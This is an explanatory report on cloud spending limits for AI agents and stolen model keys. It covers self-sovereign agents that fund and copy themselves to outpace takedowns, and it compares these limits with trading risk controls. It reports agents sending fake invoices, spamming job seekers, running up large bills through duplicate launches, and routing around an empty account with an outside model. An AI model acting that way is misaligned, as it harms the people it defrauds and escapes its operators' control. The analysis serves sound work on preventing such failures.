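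Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a thief who made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and cost the victim nearly $1 million. That is about $2 a call and $125,000 an hour. The thief supplied a resale service called Jet Night, which offered unlimited use for about $60 a month.

A stolen model key is more attractive to a thief than a stolen machine because the thief can resell access at once, without running the models. A cryptocurrency miner has to set up machines and run them for days, and may earn as little as the PurpleUrchin miners did. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said criminals pay little for a private person's AI account but will pay for a company's, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. This may be partly because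 company accounts usually have larger quotas.

### Which limits existed and which acted

The table shows how each limit applied in the two cases.

| Limit | DN42 agent | Stolen Bedrock keys |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up checks | Existed, but the operator had already passed them | Existed, but the agency had already passed them |
| Quotas | Existed, but were large enough for the original machines and more | Existed, but allowed $14,000 of model use in a day |
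| Spend cap | AWS didn't yet offer one | AWS didn't offer one to established customers |
| Budget alert | Available, but gave no warning before the card charge | Available, but gave no warning before the card charge |
| Prepaid balance | None, because the account was postpaid | None, because the account was postpaid |
| Fraud hold | Possible, but no report that AWS imposed one in time | Possible, but no report that AWS imposed one in time |
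| Physical shortage | AWS had ordinary machines available | Bedrock had capacity available |

The quotas may have slowed the spending, but they didn't keep it small. The agent's five original machines used 240 vCPUs, so the operator's quota was at least that large unless the agent spread them over several regions. The operator may never have asked for a quota that large, since AWS raises these quotas automatically as an account uses more.

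At $5 per million tokens, $14,000 buys 2.8 billion tokens, or about 1.9 million a minute for a day. Bedrock has a separate quota for each model, so the thieves could have reached that rate by using two or three models at once without exceeding any quota.

Budget alerts failed because of the billing delay. InfoQ reports that the cost data behind AWS's budget tool lags by up to 24 hours. At their average rates of spending, the DN42 agent would have passed a $100 budget after 22 minutes and the Bedrock thieves after about ten, but an alert could have arrived a day later. Even a budget that automatically cut off access would have been too late to prevent most of the spending.

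In both cases, the first sign of trouble was a charge to the customer's card. AWS normally charges monthly, so a charge after one day suggests that it had noticed something unusual and wanted payment early. The early charge probably saved the DN42 operator a lot of money, because another 20 days at the same rate would have cost about $131,000.

A customer with free credits may not get even that signal. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that an attacker had stolen one of its model keys and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was presumably no card charge to reveal the theft.

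### Controls that act at launch

AWS registers a request to start a machine immediately but may take a day to work out what the machine has cost, so a customer can limit spending more reliably by controlling what an agent may start. Schmidt recommends this approach, and the tools for it existed before either incident.

A company that groups its accounts into an AWS organisation can use service control policies to deny particular actions to everyone in an account, including its administrators. If a policy had denied large machine types, AWS would have refused the DN42 agent's first launch. Even with full access to its own account, the agent couldn't have lifted the rule without access to the organisation's main account. The policies don't apply to the main account, so a hobbyist with only one account would have to create a second one for the agent.

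Schmidt argues that limiting an agent to small machines caps the damage it can do. This is true only if something also limits the number of machines. Suppose a policy allowed only machines with two vCPUs that cost $0.02 an hour. With a quota of 240 vCPUs, the agent could start 120 machines, for $2.40 an hour. Without a quota, it could start thousands. The policy would also have to cover load balancers and other services, and neither the policy nor the quota would limit the cost of traffic.

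Policies can also block expensive models, or all of Bedrock. This is safer than leaving a service switched off. In several of the thefts investigated by Google's security company Mandiant, the victim's AI services were off until the intruders used the stolen keys to switch them on, according to Help Net Security. A service control policy would have blocked the services regardless of the account's own settings. AWS Fundamentals' *SCPs, RCPs, and a kill switch* reports that AWS has raised the number of policies a customer can attach to each account from five to ten. The newsletter considers separate accounts of little use without such policies, an activity log and spending limits.

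The next safeguard is a launch alert. AWS's CloudTrail service records each request to start a machine, run a model or build resources from a template, usually within minutes. If the DN42 operator had received an alert and shut the agent down within 15 minutes, the bill at the average rate would have been about $68. At the agency, the same response would have limited the loss to about $146. But the thief who supplied Jet Night would still have spent about $31,000 in that time. An alert doesn't stop the spending by itself, so an operator who is asleep also needs software that cuts off access automatically.

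Alerts are harder to set for models than for machines. A business with a chatbot may legitimately call a model thousands of times a day, so an alert on each call would be useless. An alert on any model the business doesn't normally use would be much more informative. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) also advises security teams to watch for sudden changes in the ratio of input to output tokens.

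### Narrow and short-lived credentials

An operator can also restrict the credential itself. The agency's chatbot needed only one cheap model, so its key could have allowed only that one. A thief could still have used that model, but if it cost a fifth as much as the ones the thieves used, the same number of tokens would have cost $2,800 instead of $14,000. InfoQ claims that existing AWS controls would have blocked the calls in both incidents, but in the agency's case that is true only of calls to other models.

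A key with no Bedrock rights would have protected the agency from this kind of theft. rud.is (2026), a security blog, described the theft of decoy keys that the blogger had planted. Ten seconds after one theft, before any person could have reacted to an alert, someone tried to use the key to call a cheap Bedrock model, and AWS refused because the key lacked permission. The same thing had happened with another decoy on a different day.

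The agency's keys were also static, so they worked until someone revoked them. AWS can automatically supply a program with temporary credentials that expire after a set time, often within hours. AWS argues on its security blog that long-term keys don't suit cloud software that starts and stops constantly.

Expiry limits losses only if the credential expires before its holder can spend much. The DN42 agent's key was due to expire the following week, according to the agent, and a week at $272 an hour costs about $45,700. When a key expires, the holder can no longer use it to call a model, but any machines the holder has already started keep running and costing money. The operator of an agent that rents machines therefore also needs something that shuts the machines down.

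Like spend caps, all these controls work only if the operator wants to limit the agent, as the DN42 operator presumably did.

### The accounting agent

In a third case, the agent spent much faster. A financial company had assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), summarising a later Mandiant report on AI risk, says the agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent also disrupted live business transactions.

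*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) traces the trouble to a corrupted empty value in a record. A formatting tool failed on it, and the agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person. Nobody had attacked the agent. It could disrupt transactions because the company had given it permission to change its billing databases as well as read them.

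The agent spent at least $830 a minute, so a spend cap with a ten-minute delay would have allowed more than $8,000 in charges. Rules against large machines wouldn't have helped, because the agent had permission to make its calls. Churchill recommends checking a budget before each paid call. At about $3.33 a call, a $500 budget would have stopped the agent after 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds.

SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* describes a simulation in which the security company Forcepoint tested this kind of control. An unprotected research agent read a source that an attacker had filled with endless related topics. It made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10, and stopped there only because Forcepoint had set that maximum for the demonstration. A second agent had limits on its calls and on how deeply it could follow topics, as well as an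 automatic cut-off. It stopped after one call, which cost $0.02.

The simulation used a fixed price per call, but real prices vary. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives an example of a conversation whose cost per turn rises from $0.001 to about $0.50 by the hundredth turn, because the model processes a longer history each time. A limit on the number of calls is therefore a poor substitute for a limit in dollars.

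### Exposed keys and disputed bills

When AWS finds that a customer's key has become public, for example because a developer uploaded it with some code, it can attach a quarantine policy to the key's user. The policy denies some actions that thieves commonly take, such as starting machines, but it doesn't disable the key entirely, so the customer still has to revoke it. In the agency's case, the thieves took the key directly from a machine, so there may have been no public copy for AWS to find.

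Revoking the key may not end the theft, because some intruders in the incidents Mandiant investigated had created extra accounts and disguised one as an internal tool for reducing bills. Revocation does hurt the resellers, though. Jet Night announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked their keys.

The AWS customer agreement makes the customer bear the loss by default, and Infor.pl notes that providers bill stolen model calls like ordinary usage. Under AWS's general "shared responsibility model", AWS protects its data centres and underlying systems, and customers protect their keys and settings. AWS Fundamentals mentions a developer whose bill jumped from about $100 a month to $4,000 in two days. When the developer asked for help on Reddit, the most popular reply was to read the model.

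AWS sometimes reduces a bill. It cut the DN42 operator's bill by $4,637, or 71%, close to the three quarters that Google waived for Wang's overnight training job. *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode* (Willison, 2024) reports that in 2024 AWS refunded a customer whose storage account had received 100 million unwanted requests in a day. AWS described that refund as an exception. InfoQ doesn't report whether the agency received any reduction.

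Reducing a bill shifts part of the loss to the provider but doesn't change how much compute the agent or thief used. The DN42 operator paid about 29 cents for each dollar of AWS services. Operators can't count on such a discount, because AWS decides case by case and is less likely to be generous a second time. The thieves who used the agency's keys paid AWS nothing, regardless of what the agency eventually owed.

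## Agents that pay for their own compute

The DN42 agent and the thieves who took the agency's keys both spent on accounts that other people had opened. An agent with its own money could rent machines without a lender, a victim or an operator's card. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that obtains the resources it needs to keep running without human involvement. In April they argued that such agents were a near-term possibility, though they accepted that none yet existed.

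### Earning, renting and copying

The agent that Qu and colleagues describe first earns money online, for instance by freelancing, publishing or trading. Customers pay into a cryptocurrency wallet, which belongs in practice to whoever holds its secret key. A bank would want to know who the account holder is, but a wallet requires no identity. The agent pays all its costs from this wallet and keeps a reserve for bad periods. It can sustain itself if:

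E[*R*] ≥ *C*<sub>inf</sub> + *C*<sub>tool</sub> + *C*<sub>cloud</sub> + *C*<sub>tx</sub> + *C*<sub>retry</sub>

Here E[*R*] is the revenue the agent expects over a period such as a week. The costs, in order, are for running its model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, making transactions and repeating failed attempts. The cost of repeated attempts, which would include the DN42 agent's duplicate machines, is easy to underestimate.

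Once the agent has saved enough money, it rents another machine and installs a copy of itself there, which then does the same. An agent that runs on only one machine stops when the host switches that machine off, however much money it has. A group of copies survives if it starts new ones faster than providers shut them down, which Qu and colleagues write as λ<sub>spawn</sub> > λ<sub>takedown</sub>. The agent also has to adapt as platforms change their rules and sources of income disappear, so it tests changes to its own code and reverses those that make things worse.

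An agent can pay for its own compute only if sellers accept payment from software. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API, which sell access to language models and take cryptocurrency, and say that some cloud services are starting to take it too. They also point to x402 and Google's AP2, two systems that let software make payments.

Qu and colleagues didn't build a self-sovereign agent. They collected reports of its separate abilities and argued that someone could combine them.

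| Step | Evidence that Qu and colleagues cite | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Earning | One agent reportedly made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts | An agent could earn more than it costs to run, at least in a narrow line of work |
| Paying | Some agents already control wallets, and some model services take cryptocurrency | An agent could buy everything it needs this way |
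| Copying | A project called Spore.fun lets agents reproduce in a shared environment | Copies could spread across separate providers faster than the providers remove them |
| Adapting | Agents can write and test code | An agent could keep changing itself for long periods without breaking |

Earning money is the weakest step. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, in which an agent called Manus succeeded on about 2.5% of them. That result is from 2025, and newer models probably do better. But Qu and colleagues also point out that small early mistakes build up over a long job, and that an agent's attempts to improve itself can damage its existing abilities. Most agents with their own wallets have so far relied on a single source of income, typically issuing a joke cryptocurrency.

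Few tests count an agent's costs as well as its revenue, so it is hard to tell whether any of these agents made a profit. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, says its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour. A week at that rate would cost $168, leaving $32 of the blogging agent's $200 for everything else. On a machine that cost $50 an hour, the $200 would pay for only four hours.

### Who controls the wallet

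A developer could give every copy of an agent its own wallet, make all the copies share one, or let each copy keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus into a shared one. If all the copies share a single wallet, the developer can restrain them by withdrawing the money, but nobody can do that if the wallets are separate. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because those arrangements give the developer a reason to build the agent.

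Qu and colleagues also stress that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the underlying network, but some of the money in it can be blocked. Agents often pay in stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar, and Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can block an address from moving it. They suggest that the law should allow the freezing or seizure of an agent's funds. That would be a cap on compute that neither the agent nor its developer could lift, though someone would first have to connect the wallet to the agent.

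Qu and colleagues disagree with critics who expect cloud companies and governments to stop self-sovereign agents. They argue that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", since an agent can spread itself across providers and countries. They may be right, but an agent that only a few obscure hosts would accept might survive for years without acquiring much compute.

### What payment in advance does to the limits

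Low starting quotas and fraud holds help protect providers from unpaid bills when customers pay after use. If an agent instead pays in advance for each hour on a machine that costs $50 an hour, the provider stops the machine when the money runs out and loses nothing.

A seller who takes prepayment by card still bears some risk, because the cardholder can dispute the charge after the customer has used the machine. A cryptocurrency payment is harder to reverse. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, point out that a settled payment stands even if the agent then revises its answer. A seller paid this way has little financial reason to check who the buyer is or to limit what they buy.

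A seller still has other reasons to limit an agent that pays for its own compute. It has a fixed number of machines and may want to share them among its customers, and the law may require it to identify those customers. It can also refuse to sell to the agent.

Prepayment moves the risk from the seller to the agent, which can lose its deposit if the host closes the account. If each host kept a $200 deposit, losing two copies a day would cost the agent $400 a day on top of its rent. Takedowns can therefore stop a group of copies by using up its money, even if the group could otherwise replace lost copies fast enough to keep up.

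The total compute that a prepaying agent can acquire depends on its funds, and the rate depends on the seller's quotas and stock. Suppose a seller had 100 H100s and rented them at the October 2026 index price of $2.74 an hour each. An agent with $5,000 could rent all of them for about 18 hours. An agent with $50,000 could spend only about $6,600 in a day, because the seller would have no more GPUs to rent.

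### How long $5,000 lasts

On a machine that costs $50 an hour, an agent with $5,000 can run for 100 hours, or just over four days.

Earnings extend this. If the agent starts with *W* dollars, pays *c* dollars an hour and earns *e* dollars an hour, then as long as *e* is less than *c* the money lasts:

*W* / (*c* − *e*) hours

If the agent earns $40 an hour, the $5,000 lasts 500 hours. At $49 an hour, it lasts 5,000 hours, or nearly seven months. At $50 or more, it lasts as long as customers keep paying and the host keeps renting to the agent.

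The agent also needs the income to arrive in time. Suppose a customer will pay it $10,000 for a job that takes 200 hours. The fee exactly covers the cost of the job, but if the customer pays on completion, the agent runs out of money halfway through. A human contractor might borrow to finish the job, but an agent that nobody will lend to has to choose smaller jobs or ask for part of the fee in advance.

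A loss-making agent gains nothing by copying itself, because two copies on the same $5,000 last 50 hours instead of 100. But if each machine earns $55 an hour and rents for $50, the agent saves $5 an hour and can give a new copy its own $5,000 after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If every copy did the same, their number would double every six weeks. After 11 months there would be 256 machines, with a combined rent of $12,800 an hour.

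Growth like that would probably slow well before then, because the copies would all offer the same service and compete with one another for customers. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to push down freelancers' pay for standard digital tasks, and lower prices would reduce the agents' own income too. Still, an agent's starting funds cap its compute only while it loses money.

### Services that sell to agents

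The services that agents can buy from differ mainly in whether a person is responsible for the payment. Under Cloudflare's arrangement with Stripe, the agent has no funds of its own and the user is responsible for the bill. The agent picks services from a catalogue and has to ask the user for a payment method if none is on file.

Stripe's default limit of $100 a month with each provider would pay for two hours on the $50-an-hour machine. Prisma, which sells databases through Stripe's service, checks the limit before it changes a customer's plan. An agent on the default limit could buy Prisma's $49 plan but not its $129 one. Charges for extra usage count towards the same limit. Prisma's check is similar to the one Amazon Braket makes before a purchase, at least for the fixed part of the price.

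Cloudflare says that any platform whose users are signed in can take Stripe's place, so a company that makes coding agents could open accounts for its customers. Another platform might set a higher default limit than Stripe's. Cloudflare suggests only budget alerts for users who raise the limit.

Conway Cloud doesn't require a person. According to Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, it rents out servers and model use in exchange for stablecoins, without an account or an identity check. Its maker, Conway Research, also publishes *automaton*, software for an agent that pays for its own compute, and describes the rule as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Because there is no account holder and no credit, no one receives a bill later. Qu and colleagues note that if the agent did some harm, liability would fall on its developers or operators, who might be hard to trace after many rounds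 of copying and self-modification.

Bankless also reported an objection from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He argued that Ethereum should provide guardrails for AI rather than enable unchecked autonomy.

### How much compute cryptocurrency can buy

Nobody seems to have published a count of the GPUs that sellers offer for cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues don't estimate it, and Bankless wrote that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at a meaningful scale. Conway's creator, who goes by Sigil, said he had bought more servers and would expand the capacity for running models next. This suggests a small business that was still adding machines as demand grew. Ordinary servers could host an agent's program and files, but not run a large language model.

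An agent can reach many more GPUs through services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests on to models that other companies run. The agent pays the intermediary in cryptocurrency, and the intermediary pays the model company in the usual way. The intermediary's limits then cap the agent's use, as do the model company's limits on the intermediary. The agent can use those GPUs only to get answers from a model, not for other work such as training a model of its own.

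The cryptocurrency market also matters less when a person is willing to help the agent. An operator can exchange the agent's coins for dollars and rent H100s from an ordinary provider, subject to that provider's checks and quotas.

### Spending from a wallet

Chen and colleagues tested how well AI agents manage money by giving 12 models small budgets to buy data through x402, which lets a program pay for a single web request. The payments were real transfers of USDC, but the sellers in the 80 payment tasks were simulated. Some sellers tried to cheat, for example by charging more than the listed price or asking the agent to pay again for data it had already bought.

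Nine of the 12 models fell for at least one trick. When a seller asked for a second payment, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine of these requests, although Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company, refused them all. The best models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, each passed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. Each model attempted each task only once. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway that the agents used.

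The costs of the test's 76 research questions matter more for a cap on compute. Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 per question on data, while running the model cost $2.20. The budget covered only the data, so an operator who capped the agent's wallet at a few cents per question would still have paid more than 300 times as much to run the model as the agent spent on data. Across the 12 models, running the model made up between 58% and 99.9% of the cost of research. A wallet limits an agent's total spending only if the agent also has to pay for its own model from it.

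### What agents have earned

In 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 $5,000 and four days of internet access, and told it to make as much money as possible (Wiblin, 2026). The agent earned nothing in any of four runs. If it had been paying $50 an hour for a machine, it would have had $200 left after the four days.

Anthropic has since released stronger models, but a later test with other companies' models had the same result. Build Fast with AI (2026) reported in September that the company Bottleneck Labs had given seven leading models 72 hours to make money. Each had a computer, an email account, a Stripe account and $300 in a bank account, but none earned any revenue.

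The test cost about $3,200, including about $2,800 to run the models, according to codekk's *AI Daily Digest* (2026). Running the models cost roughly $5.56 an hour for each agent. The agents had $2,100 between them, so someone else must have covered at least $1,100. If each agent had paid for its own model out of its $300, the money would have lasted about 54 hours on average, and the agents would have stopped before the test ended.

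Some of the agents also behaved badly. One, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers fake invoices totaling $12,431, and another collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Qu and colleagues had warned that an agent under pressure to earn might drift into fraud if honest work paid less, but in this test neither fraud nor honest work earned any money.

An agent called Sami had much longer than three or four days to start a business. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* (samiopenlife), a blog post written in the agent's voice, describes running on a budget of $30 a day. A client paid Sami $50 for a small program in the second week, and it earned nothing else in the 79 days. The $50 would have covered less than two days of its costs.

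Enterprise DNA, a business training company, presented what is apparently the same agent as a success. It described an experiment in which five agents ran out of money while one, also called Sami, was still running five months later. It concluded that at least one agent could support itself, but warned that the story came from a single thread on the social network X. If the blog's figures are right, somebody else provided about $2,320 of the $2,370 that Sami spent in its first 79 days, so the agent may still be running only because a sponsor kept funding it.

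Most agents that pay for their own compute seem to run out of money. On the website build or die, agents run until a deposit is used up. Its page *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have stopped, some because their users switched them off early. The list leaves out agents that are still running, so it doesn't show what share survive.

At least one agent has reportedly reached its target. *I gave my AI agent $50* describes an owner's challenge to an agent to earn $750 for a computer, and the agent succeeded, according to the owner. On the first day, the agent published a free set of prompts and made $3.55 from one person who chose to pay. Sales picked up on the second day, after the owner's post about the experiment drew more than 200,000 views on Reddit. Customers may have been paying largely for the story, which few later agents could sell again. Even the full $750 would rent the $50-an-hour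 machine for only 15 hours.

An empty account doesn't always stop an agent. Wiblin reports that one agent found its assigned account out of credit and used a free model from elsewhere.

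## Credit and margin limits on trading algorithms compared with cloud limits

A seller whose customer pays in advance has little financial reason to limit what that customer buys. But a trading algorithm, a program that sends orders to buy and sell investments, sometimes thousands a second, often trades partly on credit. If it loses more than its owner can pay, the broker loses money too. Regulators in the US and the UK therefore require brokers to limit what these programs can do.

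In the US, the limits depend on what the algorithm trades. For shares and other securities, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires the broker to check each order against a credit or capital limit. For futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, Regulation 1.73 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) places a similar duty on the firm that guarantees the trade. In both markets, the trader may also have to post margin, which is collateral against possible losses.

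### A share order

Before 2011, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, a practice known as naked access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced Rule 15c3-5, gives the example of a malfunctioning algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places $720 million of orders ($6 million a second for 120 seconds). Overshoot on a cloud bill is calculated the same way, by multiplying the rate of spending by the delay.

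Rule 15c3-5 removes the delay by requiring the broker's system to reject an order before it reaches the market if it would take the customer past a pre-set limit. The broker counts orders as the customer enters them, without waiting to see which ones lead to trades. One commenter asked to count only completed trades, but the SEC refused because a fast algorithm can build up a large exposure before the results come back. The SEC did let brokers discount open orders if their models show that few will lead to trades.

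In the SEC's example, a broker can divide a customer's $1 million credit limit into $200,000 for each of five exchanges, but it can't then raise the limit at one exchange because the customer isn't using the others. Suppose the customer's algorithm has already used $150,000 at the first exchange and orders 3,000 more shares at $20. The order would bring the total there to $210,000, so the broker rejects it, even though $800,000 of credit is unused at the other exchanges. The algorithm can send the same order to the second exchange, where the broker accepts it.

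The broker also has to check orders for mistakes. In an SEC example, a customer who wants 2,000 shares at $2 enters an order for two shares at $2,000, and the broker can catch the error by comparing the order with the market price. Brokers must also look for duplicate orders, and a similar check at AWS might have caught the DN42 agent's duplicate machines.

Margin applies once the order leads to a trade. Suppose the customer pays $30,000 toward the shares and borrows the other $30,000 from the broker. If the price falls to $15, the shares are worth $45,000 and the customer's stake shrinks to $15,000. A broker that requires a stake of at least 40% of the shares' value, or $18,000, will ask for another $3,000 and may sell shares if the customer doesn't pay. If the price instead drops to $8 before the broker can sell, the shares are worth $24,000, and the broker has to recover the remaining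 $6,000 of the loan from the customer or lose it.

Regulators also set minimum margin rules for brokers. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026) approved new standards for margin during the trading day, proposed by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers. The standards replace older rules for day traders.

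### A futures order

Futures trades go through a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers so neither has to worry about the other failing to pay. The clearing house deals with clearing firms, each of which guarantees its customers' trades. Regulation 1.73, as reproduced by the legal website FindLaw, requires a clearing firm to set a limit for each customer based on position size, order size, margin or something similar. If the customer trades electronically, software must check each order against the limit.

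Suppose a contract worth $250,000 requires $15,000 of margin, and the clearing firm lets a customer hold positions that require up to $600,000 of margin, which is enough for 40 contracts. If a customer who has 35 contracts orders ten more, the total would require $675,000, so the software rejects the order. It would accept an order for five. If the customer buys those five and the price then falls by 2%, the 40 contracts lose $200,000. The clearing firm must pay the clearing house even if the customer can't pay the clearing firm.

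Larger positions also require the clearing firm to hold more of its own capital. The CFTC's formula, as republished on the website CustomsMobile, includes 8% of the margin required on customers' positions, which is $48,000 for the customer with 40 contracts. A CFTC rule described in Reg Compliance Watch's *CFTC final rule* also bars a futures broker from letting a customer withdraw money needed for initial margin. If this customer had $650,000 in the account, they could withdraw at most $50,000.

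Often one firm executes a futures trade and another clears it. Under the CFTC's *Customer Clearing Documentation, Timing of Acceptance for Clearing, and Clearing Member Risk* (2012), the clearing firm sets the limit because it bears the financial risk, and the executing firm must check orders against that limit. The clearing firm must also monitor positions during the day and overnight, and run a stress test at least once a week on any account that could seriously harm the firm.

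The futures industry group FIA objected that firms couldn't always check orders before execution, for instance when a trader used several platforms at once. The CFTC kept the requirement for automated checks on electronic orders but allowed other controls for trades made by phone or on a trading floor.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. It had been subject to Rule 15c3-5 for about a year when a software error lasting about 45 minutes caused it to lose more than $460 million.

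According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the error came from Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was complete. Knight moved this counter to another part of the software in 2005 and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

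In July 2012 a Knight technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on old code called Power Peg, so orders with that setting started Power Peg on the eighth server.

Knight could have caught the problem before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Before the market opened at 9:30, Knight had received 212 customer orders meant for the opening auction. Power Peg kept sending smaller orders for each of them, however many shares it had already traded. The smaller orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working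 correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had unintentionally bought a net $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold a net $3.15 billion of others. The account that held these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to the system that sent orders. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

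Knight relied on staff to watch a monitoring tool that showed positions only after trades had happened. The tool sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. The tool was weaker than a cloud budget alert, which sends an email.

The main control Knight lacked was an automatic link between a firm-wide capital limit and order entry, which Rule 15c3-5 required. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which could have revealed that 212 orders had turned into millions. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

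The penalty was less than 3% of the loss, so the risk of such a loss already gave Knight a much stronger financial reason than the penalty to make its limits work. Knight still didn't notice that the limit was disconnected. Its compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule after a review that mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

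### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had limits that stopped orders automatically, but they blocked only part of a very large mistake. Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the financial safety of large banks and investment firms.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so the order came to about $444 billion. A data feed was down, so the field the trader used to check the total showed minus 58 million. The trader had expected to see 58 million and continued.

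Citigroup's software had hard blocks, which a trader couldn't override, and soft blocks, which a trader could. The order triggered 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The warnings all appeared in one pop-up that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader could override every soft block with one click, without scrolling through the list, and did so.

The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. They applied to each stock separately, and the main one allowed up to $2 billion per stock, about 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader meant to sell. The remaining $196 billion passed the soft warnings. One of these applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but because of the missing data it showed only that the total value "cannot be found". The trader clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the correct total of about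 $196 billion.

Citigroup's trading system then rejected another $7 billion and began selling the rest. It was designed to spread the sales over the day, so it sent the order to exchanges in small parts. While it was selling, other controls suspended orders worth $163 billion. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled what was left about 14 minutes after entering the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount, and it lost $48 million.

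The gradual selling limited the damage much as a cloud quota does, by keeping the rate low enough for someone to notice even though the total allowed was enormous. However, the team that normally watched for such problems was on leave, and the team covering for it didn't pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A third team did not send an email until 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

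A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the bank didn't introduce one in London until 11 days after the accident. Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price moved by 5%. It raised the threshold to 15% in March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the accident. The FCA found that the original threshold would have reduced the sales.

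The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018.

### The two kinds of limit side by side

The table compares the US trading rules with the cloud limits described in earlier sections.

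| | Share broker's limits | Futures clearing firm's limits | Cloud provider's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the check happens | Before each order reaches the market | Before execution for electronic orders, then throughout the day and overnight | Before launch for quotas; usually after use for spend caps |
| Required or chosen | Required by the SEC | Required by the CFTC | Chosen by the provider or account owner |
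| Who bears a loss | Customer, then the broker if the customer can't pay | Customer, then the clearing firm if the customer can't pay | Account holder, then the provider if the bill goes unpaid |
| Who sees the total | Broker, for orders sent through it to any exchange | Clearing firm, for all the trades it clears | Provider, for its own services only |
| What raises the limit | Broker's review of the customer's finances and trading | Clearing firm's review; more collateral also supports larger positions | Payments, usage, account age or a request |
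| Who can override it | Broker | Clearing firm | Provider for quotas; account owner for spend caps |

### Checking an order and checking a machine

A broker can check an order in advance because the order includes its size. An order for 3,000 shares at no more than $20 each can't cost over $60,000. Amazon Braket can check quantum tasks in the same way, but the cost of an ordinary cloud machine depends on how long it runs.

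A broker can't predict how much a customer will lose on shares, so it limits the size of the position. Such a limit resembles a quota more than a spend cap. If the broker counts only open orders and current holdings, an algorithm with a $1 million limit can buy and sell $1 million of shares 50 times in a month, trading $50 million in each direction without exceeding its limit.

For a broker, limiting what a customer holds at one time is usually enough. When the algorithm sells its shares, the customer gets most of the money back and the broker's exposure ends. Rented compute cannot be resold once used. An agent that runs one machine for 50 months uses 50 months of compute and pays 50 months' rent, even though it never holds more than one machine. A position limit therefore limits a trader's losses better than a quota limits an agent's compute.

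Soft blocks also have a close cloud equivalent in budget alerts, which inform a person who may be asleep, busy or used to ignoring warnings. At Citigroup, the trader was awake and looking at the screen, and the $196 billion order still went through. An operator who approves an agent's requests for more credit could easily develop the same habit of ignoring warnings. Citigroup's hard blocks, by contrast, worked even though the trader didn't realise anything was wrong.

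### Who can change the limit

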